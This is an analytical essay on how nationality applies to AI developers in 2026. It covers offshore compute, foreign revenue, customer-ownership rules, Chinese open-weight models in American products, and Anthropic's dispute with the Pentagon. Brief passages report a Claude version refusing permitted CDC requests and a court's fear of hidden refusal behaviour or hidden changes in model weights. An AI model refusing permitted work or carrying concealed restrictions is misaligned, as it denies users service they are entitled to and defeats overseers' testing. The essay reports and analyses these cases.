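The US government has another reason to worry about who guards these sites. A data centre in Abu Dhabi needs a copy of an OpenAI model's weights to run the model. The contract can make OpenAI the only lawful user, but preventing theft depends on physical security. If the Emirati government seized the machines, they would be hard to maintain and replace without American suppliers, but a stolen copy of the weights would remain useful until better models came out.

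In Europe the host government causes less concern. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* mentions that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal in August 2026 for computing power from a data centre in Norway. The supplier, Volta Infra Holdings, was a start-up less than a year old. A Norwegian site can keep a European customer's data in Europe, but it gives little protection against an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, which applied to the company's foreign users wherever the servers were.

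### Anthropic's suppliers

Most of Anthropic's computing comes from companies that compete with it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026) report the S-1's terms for the four American suppliers below. The Nscale figures come from a person familiar with the deal, whom Reuters quoted in CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*.

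| Supplier | Commitment | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | $110 billion through 2036 | The same |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | The same |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | Either side can end the main contracts on 90 days' notice |
| Nscale | $45 billion over six years | 460 megawatts in West Virginia |

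Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models. If Google needed more chips for Gemini, it would have a reason to put Anthropic's orders second. Anthropic tells investors that its reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The partners also sell Claude to their own customers and can see some of Anthropic's prices.

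Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the least secure. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), includes a clause that would let Elon Musk take back, within 90 days, the capacity that trains a competitor's models. He would give up $1.25 billion a month, which probably protects Anthropic better than the contract does.

To spread its risk, Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its software can move jobs between them. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases the equipment itself, and other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day operation. The lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The plan makes Anthropic less dependent on its rivals but commits it to paying for the equipment even if demand falls.

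A problem at one of Anthropic's computing suppliers would affect work on future models before it affected customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use, and Anthropic could cut these back without cutting off any paying customers.

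Nscale, which Josh Payne founded in London in 2024, is the clearest foreign supplier on the list, but its nationality matters little. Its campus for Anthropic is in West Virginia, so although the British government could give orders to Nscale's managers, American authorities have power over the site, the chips and the customer. Anthropic's most serious foreign dependence is on TSMC, which isn't in the table. All four chip designers rely on TSMC, so using four kinds of chip protects Anthropic against a dispute with Google but does little against a blockade of Taiwan.

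### A Chinese model trained in Malaysia

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou rents 10,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Johor, Malaysia, from a company with Singaporean owners. The developer's engineers upload their code and data from China, train a model for three months and copy the weights back, while the chips stay in Malaysia. If the model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, the weights take up one terabyte and would download in a little over two hours on a good office connection.

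In peacetime, a model that a Hangzhou company trains on Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, belongs to the company and is Chinese by most of the tests in this field. The company can sell it, publish it or keep it secret, and its engineers in China learn how to train the next one. Malaysia earns money from electricity, land and a few jobs, and Nvidia profits from the chips. An analyst who counted only the chips inside China would underestimate Chinese capability. Counting the Johor chips as Malaysian capability would be just as misleading, since Malaysia gains no ability to train models from them.

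Under American sanctions, the developer would keep the model it has already copied, but it could lose its next training run and the machines in Johor that serve its customers outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

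The United States can't switch off the chips itself, so it has to threaten the operator with losing access to new chips, spare parts and loans. Malaysia may help, as it did after the Megaspeed listing, when its trade ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. But an operator with one big Chinese tenant might go out of business if it obeyed, so it has less to lose by stalling than Amazon or Microsoft would. The sanctions would delay the developer, but they would also give it a reason to buy Chinese chips, which are slower and use more power, and the United States would lose some of its control over later models.

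In a war between the United States and China, the data centre in Johor would probably be of little use to either country. Malaysia would have strong reasons to stay neutral and could shut it down. The cables to China might fail, and the Chinese navy couldn't easily protect a building that depends on the Malaysian grid. China could still use the copied weights, but only on chips it already had at home. If those chips could run 5,000 copies of the model, the 10,000 chips in Johor would not increase that number.

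## Customers and revenue abroad

Chinese developers rent chips in South-East Asia partly to serve customers outside China, and American developers sell to most of the world. Some people conclude that a company with mostly foreign customers is barely national, or that its government will hesitate to cut off those customers. Both conclusions depend on how much of the business is foreign, and developers publish little about that.

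| Developer | Share abroad | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Just over a third | Revenue in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Nearly 80% | Consumer use of Claude, September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Perhaps nine tenths | Weekly ChatGPT users in 2026 (a rough estimate, explained below) |
| Alphabet | About half | Revenue of the whole group in 2024, mostly advertising |
| MiniMax | Over 70% | Revenue in the first nine months of 2025 |

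Anthropic's two figures differ because one measures sales and the other covers consumers. Reuters, which saw a confidential version of the prospectus, reported that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of almost $4.6 billion in sales, which leaves a little over $1.5 billion from abroad. Customers who pay by usage brought in about $3.8 billion of the total, and subscriptions only $789 million. The 80% figure, which Business Standard reported, covers consumers outside the United States, many of whom pay nothing and so add nothing to sales.

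Even the revenue figure is less precise than it appears, because American accounting rules let a company choose how it assigns sales to countries. Many use the billing address, so an American bank that uses Claude in its Mumbai office counts as an American customer.

OpenAI hasn't published its revenue by country. It publishes a lot of data about its users, but mostly as rankings and growth rates. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of active users on individual plans mainly write in a language other than English. This is a poor measure of how many users are abroad, since it counts someone writing in Spanish in Texas and leaves out someone writing in English in Lagos.

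A better estimate is that Americans were about a ninth of ChatGPT's users in August and a tenth by December, when the total passed 1.2 billion. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users, roughly 115 million people, will use ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) gives more than 1 billion weekly users worldwide in August. The forecast could be well off, but it would have to be too low by a factor of four or five for most of ChatGPT's users to be American.

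The United States probably accounts for a much larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of its users. Only about 100 million people and businesses pay for ChatGPT, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). OpenAI now sells advertising in more than 40 countries. Advertisers outside the United States bring in a growing share of its advertising revenue, but the company gave no figure, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads Worldwide*.

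Among Chinese developers, MiniMax has the clearest figures because it published a prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Its revenue was only about $53 million over nine months, and more than 70% of that came from outside mainland China, largely from apps such as Talkie, which lets people chat with invented characters. MiniMax's foreign share was about twice Anthropic's, but I doubt anyone in Washington or Beijing regards it as less Chinese than Anthropic is American.

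### The transnationality index

The index on which Nestlé has scored above 90% is the transnationality index of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It is the plain average of three percentages:

index = (foreign share of assets + foreign share of sales + foreign share of employees) ÷ 3

A hypothetical American AI developer has $100 billion of assets, $4 billion of them abroad. It makes $3.5 billion of its $10 billion in annual sales abroad, a split much like Anthropic's, and 900 of its 5,000 staff work in other countries. Its foreign shares of assets, sales and staff are 4%, 35% and 18%, so its index, the average of the three, is 19%. The hundred large multinationals that UNCTAD ranks have averaged around 60% in recent years, though UNCTAD picks them for the size of their foreign assets.

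The index works better for companies that own factories than for companies that rent computers. If the invented developer spent $20 billion of its cash on data centres in Norway, its foreign assets would rise to 24% and the index to about 26%. If it rented them by the hour instead, it would run the same models on the same machines, but the index would stay at 19%. A developer that has just raised a lot of money also holds mostly cash, so the foreign share of its assets partly depends on where it keeps its bank accounts.

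The size of the home country also affects the index. If a French developer had the same assets and staff but sold 90% of its output abroad because France is a smaller market, its index would be 37%. The index counts a sale from Paris to Munich as foreign but not one from San Francisco to Boston, which is about six times as far.

The index also leaves out who holds voting power in a company, which government can give it orders, and everyone who uses its products without paying. This last gap is large for open-weight models. When a foreign bank runs a free copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba may gain influence abroad, but its foreign sales don't change.

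### Rules on customers' nationality

Developers decide which countries to serve, and some now also consider who owns the customer. OpenAI does not operate in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. In July 2024 it began blocking software in unsupported places from connecting to its models. Limits based on the user's location don't by themselves stop a Chinese company from buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

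In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to bar organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a country it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever they operate. The bar covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services whatever its managers want, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to train rival models.

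Anthropic's rule bars ByteDance's Singapore office because its parent is headquartered in Beijing, even though global investors own most of the parent. TikTok's American joint venture falls below the rule's ownership threshold, since ByteDance kept only 19.9%. A start-up that is 40% owned by Tencent also falls below it, but Anthropic could still refuse the start-up if Tencent controlled it in some other way.

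Anthropic's rule classifies companies rather than individuals, as the US government's directive of June 2026 did. A Canadian engineer at a Californian firm was an acceptable customer under Anthropic's rule, but the Commerce Department considered the engineer a foreign person. A Chinese citizen with a green card was acceptable under both policies.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic could afford this, since its annualised revenue was then more than $5 billion and growing very fast. The estimate also depends on the rule working. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth. Based on revenue figures that the analyst firm Sacra took from the prospectus,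 the flagged customers brought in between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That group includes anyone who broke Anthropic's terms, not only Chinese-owned companies, but it shows that Anthropic earns substantial revenue from customers it says it doesn't want.

*The China Clause* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) lists the risks in Anthropic's prospectus that concern China. The American government might go further than Anthropic has and forbid it to serve customers linked to China, and the Chinese government might respond by restricting American models and applications.

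### Chinese models inside American products

In the other direction, American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which he called fast and cheap. Anysphere, the American company that makes the popular coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users worked this out within about a day, and the company confirmed it. According to Sacra, Composer 2.5 is built on the same Chinese model.

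On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a joint report on this trade. They had begun work in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The other committee was the House Homeland Security Committee. The report has five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
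2. They choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no open-weight model that competes on the same terms.
3. Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply their training data.
4. China publishes the weights as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on it, and has begun to charge for them.
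5. The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

The committees got documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash, including records of the companies' own model evaluations. They also held closed roundtables with agencies, companies and academics, consulted frontier AI developers, and received classified briefings. Part of the report is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of it.

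The second finding is the most convincing, since it is awkward for the committees and matches what Chesky said. The first is harder to quantify. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, up from 13% in April. But that share includes open models from every country, and Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. For the third finding, the committees cite federal investigations, which found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to harvest answers from American models. The American developers the committees consulted would benefit from restrictions, because they sell closed models that compete with the Chinese ones.

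The committees quote China's State Council, which wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison works well for price but less well for dependence, because Beijing can't recall a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. Its leverage is over the next version. The committees do have some evidence that later versions may come with more restrictions. Newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

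Most companies that use the models had defended doing so before the report came out. Cursor staff said that only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 went into the Chinese base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Hosting the models in the United States also addresses part of the security concern. According to Sacra, Fireworks, an American company that runs models for others, offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 only from servers in the United States and keeps none of the customers' data. Chinese intelligence officers can't demand records from a Chinese company that never receives them. But hosting in the United States doesn't fix flaws or biases in the weights, the subject of the fifth finding. Customers are also less likely to look for these if the seller doesn't mention the Chinese base, as Cursor didn't at launch.

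American suppliers carry risks for Cursor as well. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX, which owns xAI, had bought Cursor. Moonshot could not have done that with Kimi K2.5, so OpenAI was the less reliable supplier for Cursor that year.

### Whether foreign customers restrain a government

The argument that foreign revenue protects foreigners has two steps. A developer that earns a lot abroad will resist an order to cut foreigners off, and its government will listen to avoid damaging one of its most valuable companies.

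June 2026 was close to an ideal test, and the government gave the order anyway. Anthropic objected in public and obeyed within hours. The foreign sales at stake were modest. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, so if just over a third still came from abroad, eighteen days of foreign sales came to about $800 million. The actual loss was smaller because the order covered only two of its models. Revenue grew by 47% in the next quarter.

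The order in which customers regained access also counts against the argument. American organisations got it back first, while Britain's request for an exemption failed. Anthropic had cut off everyone, and Americans, who made up the larger part of its business, probably put more pressure on Washington than foreigners did. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, it could have kept its American customers, and the ban on foreigners might have lasted longer.

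One point in the argument's favor is that the government lifted the restriction for everyone in less than three weeks, although it could have required identity checks and kept foreigners out. Officials also had their own reasons to want foreign customers back, since the White House's 2025 strategy called for exporting American AI to allies. But Anthropic had made security commitments by then, and nobody outside the talks can tell how much those commitments influenced the decision and how much lost sales did.

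The best evidence that foreign revenue can change a government's policy comes from chips. Nvidia earned about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, from China in its financial year to January 2025. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped it from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, without a licence. Nvidia lobbied hard, partly by arguing that the ban would give the market to Huawei, and by August the government had agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. But Nvidia had far more money at stake than Anthropic and months to lobby, and the government received a share of the sales.

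Foreign customers may have more influence after a cut-off than during one, because they can prepare for the next. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments without a frontier developer to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. In July 2026, relying on open-weight models meant using much weaker models for some tasks. They report that in a British and American test, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so six or seven times.

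The gap may have narrowed since. In September, an American developer cited by the House Homeland Security Committee found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could write complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from earlier in the year. The finding concerns one skill and comes from a competitor. But if it holds up, a ministry in Paris or Seoul that loses access to an American model can replace more of what it lost, and the United States gives up more by cutting it off.

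Beijing would face the same choice if it considered restricting its developers' best models to China. MiniMax would lose most of its revenue, and foreign companies would have a reason to stop relying on Chinese models, even if the Chinese government wanted them to continue.

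## Companies that declare national allegiance

Several frontier developers have said publicly that the United States, or democracies in general, should lead in AI, even though a company that sells to most of the world has reasons to keep quiet about which country it prefers.

Allegiance here means a declared preference for one country over others. It differs from obedience, because a company can obey a government it dislikes or disobey one it supports. It also differs from shared interest, where a company and a government want the same outcome for their own reasons. When OpenAI argues that American AI should stay ahead of Chinese AI, it is also arguing that OpenAI should stay ahead of DeepSeek, so the argument doesn't show what OpenAI would do if its interests and America's diverged.

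The best test of whether a declaration is more than marketing is probably whether the company gave something up because of it, and expected to when it made the decision. A company that loses a contract, becomes famous for it and ends up richer still passes if it couldn't have counted on the fame. Outsiders can't apply this test very precisely, because companies like to publicise their sacrifices and rarely mention what they hope to get in return.

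### What the companies have said

| Who | When | Declaration | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palantir | August 2020 | "We have chosen sides" | Ruled out working with the Chinese Communist Party |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2024 | A democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one | None |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | China should contribute original technology and not always follow | None |
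| Meta | November 2024 | As an American company, it wants to support America's security and prosperity | None |
| Google | February 2025 | "Democracies should lead in AI development" | None |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | The US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments | Some revenue from Chinese-owned customers, under a rule it adopted in 2025 |

Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, and builds other companies' models into it rather than developing frontier models itself. In its 2020 prospectus, it warned that staying out of China might limit its growth, but it probably had little business to lose there because it depended on the US government for much of its revenue.

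When Meta made its declaration, it also exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. A few days earlier, Reuters had embarrassed Meta by reporting that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama for their own purposes. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's Andrew Bosworth, Palantir's Shyam Sankar and OpenAI's Kevin Weil. The executives gave up some of their own time, but this took nothing from their companies, which all wanted military customers.

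Google moved in the same direction. In 2018 thousands of its employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Its February 2025 post about democracies accompanied new principles that omitted that promise. The declaration made it easier for Google to win new contracts.

Anthropic's legal documents name no country. According to the prospectus it filed in October 2026, its chartered purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company would say that keeping democracies ahead in AI serves that purpose. This position is consistent, but it makes the company's preference for America conditional on America behaving like a democracy.

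Public statements by Chinese founders are harder to interpret. Liang's remark to the Chinese outlet 36Kr was about originality and didn't mention serving the state. Zhang Yiming of ByteDance sounded much more loyal in April 2018, when he apologised for content that went against "socialist core values" and promised to strengthen the Communist Party's role in the company. But regulators had just shut down one of his apps, so the apology is better evidence of compulsion than of allegiance.

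In China, even what a company gives up for its country reveals little about its allegiance. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems had delayed the model. If the report is right, using Chinese chips set DeepSeek back considerably, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it used them out of patriotism or because officials had asked.

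### "American companies" in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. She found three recurring themes: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies build technology that promotes American values and interests. She calls the third theme AI nationalism.

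William Dally of Nvidia wanted to weigh security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Leach argues that this rhetoric makes strict regulation seem un-American, which suits the companies.

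She is probably right about the effect, but her claim that senators took the theme from the industry is less well supported. Coons spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, four months before Dally spoke at the third. She also doesn't count how often each group raised the theme.

Better evidence for an industry origin comes from 2018, when a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes at an earlier Senate hearing. If anyone suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that American technology companies were a key national asset and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. In January 2025 he promised to work with President Trump against foreign governments that were "going after American companies". Meta was facing large fines in Europe at the time, so this patriotic position also served its business interests.

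### Microsoft's neutrality

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed the opposite approach, saying the technology industry should become a "trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland". He meant that companies should protect customers everywhere from cyberattacks and refuse to help any government attack them.

Microsoft's idea of neutrality was narrow. It covered cyberattacks but not military sales, and the company kept selling to the American military. In 2019, when employees objected to a contract for army headsets, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian networks, which was consistent with its promise to protect customers, though few Russians would consider it neutral.

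In April 2025 Smith made a new set of promises in Brussels, where politicians had begun to worry that Washington could order American companies to cut Europe off. Microsoft would:

- go to court, if necessary, against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe
- write that commitment into its contracts with European governments
- put its European data centres under a board of European nationals
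- keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, with legal rights for European partners to use it

Under the first promise, Microsoft would contest an order but could still obey it. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows why this is weak protection, since customers lost access within hours and a court case takes months. The code in Switzerland protects customers better, because European engineers could use it to keep the services running without Microsoft's help, at least until they needed updates.

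### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

Anthropic had a close relationship with the American military before their dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

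Anthropic's policy for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a human making the decision. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or block a particular use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

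Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other because together they treat Anthropic as both dangerous and essential.

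Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred any company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and said the Pentagon would move to "a better and more patriotic service".

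Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic hostile in the memo that justified the designation.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert sensitive military systems. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" will do so or manipulate a product's design. The second law's wording applies much more easily to an American company with good intentions.

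Lin heard the San Francisco case, which concerned the 2010 law. She blocked the government's measures provisionally in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. Michael had originally claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. By the summer the government accepted that Anthropic had no access to a model once the military had installed it, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

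The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case about the 2018 law. In April, while the United States was at war with Iran, the court refused to suspend the designation, preferring not to manage the Pentagon's suppliers "during an active military conflict" (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, the majority thought it reasonable to fear that the company might train Claude to refuse something the contract allowed.

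Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The majority's fear has some basis. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. But the agency noticed, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the model can't change by itself afterwards, so a hidden restriction would have to get past those tests. The majority's reasoning would apply to every other developer too, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

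Both rulings were in force in early December 2026. Lin's ruling stops the government from applying Trump's order across federal agencies or Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. A missile maker can therefore use Claude for payroll but not on a missile project.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding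 reasons for it.

The government opposed a rehearing of Anthropic's suit on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was public by early December.

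### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability. Elected leaders and their appointees decide how to fight, and voters can remove those leaders. A company that forbids a lawful use after soldiers have come to rely on its product has a power nobody elected it to hold. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls this "a private veto over lawful operations". It filed the only outside brief in Washington that supported the government.

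The Pentagon's best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders said that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad offer, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

Anthropic replied that it was refusing to sell Claude for two uses, not telling the military what to do. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human supervision. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

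I think the Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it to change supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop a defence contractor from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

The treatment of OpenAI also suggests that the limits themselves weren't the whole problem. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and making high-stakes automated decisions. These are three limits, one more than Anthropic insisted on.

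Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" in every contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted that wording and relies on existing law or technical safeguards to enforce its own limits. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though as a competitor he had an interest in saying so. The Pentagon may have cared most about who has the final say, or about Anthropic arguing with it in public.

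### Allegiance without obedience

Anthropic kept declaring its preference for an American lead after the American government gave it a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. In April it began giving government agencies access to Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, and put substantial resources into the work without charging national security customers. It published its paper on democratic leadership in May, two months after the designation.

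The cooperation continued through the autumn. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also told CNBC that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities". On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to approved cybersecurity teams across the American public sector. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws.

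Anthropic seems willing to refuse the government when it is a customer but not when it is a regulator. In February it refused Hegseth's demand, which was a condition for doing business, but it obeyed the June export order, which carried criminal penalties.

The money Anthropic stood to lose shows that it was serious about its two limits. It told the court that if Hegseth's measures returned, revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic made these estimates itself and had reason to make them large. Biddle has a point when he argues that the quarrel was excellent marketing, but in February Anthropic couldn't have known that it would later have a record stock market listing.

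The same losses are weak evidence of the company's allegiance to America, because it risked them by refusing an American demand. It kept helping the government afterwards, which is better evidence, though this was also good for business.

In Anthropic's view, a company could support the United States and still think its current government was asking for something undemocratic. People who think of AI companies as national teams tend to assume that a patriotic company will do what its government wants, as Hegseth did when he promised a "more patriotic" supplier.

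### What taking sides costs

Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Anthropic, left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He is not the OpenAI researcher of the same name who moved to Tencent. He wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-China statements", especially its description of China as an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues at Anthropic would disagree with that description too. One resignation does little harm to a large company, but many of the best AI researchers come from China, and those who decline a job offer for the same reason don't write about it.

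A company that works with its own country's military can also lose employees. About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven in 2018. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, quit over its Pentagon deal because she thought the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons. That month, employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's lawsuit.

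Lost markets are the easiest cost of declaring national allegiance to measure, and they have been small so far. Anthropic could easily afford its rule against Chinese-owned customers, but it lost more by refusing its own government. In September, the Pentagon was close to finishing the transfer of all its classified AI workloads off Anthropic, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

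Companies that declare national allegiance could lose more business to distrust among customers in allied countries. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative. Microsoft had taken no side in the court's dispute with Washington, but the court apparently decided to switch because the company is subject to American law.

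## European AI companies financed by American capital

The International Criminal Court could drop Microsoft's office software because a German alternative existed. For AI models, the nearest European equivalent is Mistral, which markets itself as a sovereign supplier for customers who don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies. American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds. Whether that undermines its claim to be sovereign depends on the meaning of the word, which people use in at least five ways.

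### Meanings of sovereign AI

- National ownership: a country's residents, companies or government own the developer.
- National law: only that country's courts and officials can give the developer orders.
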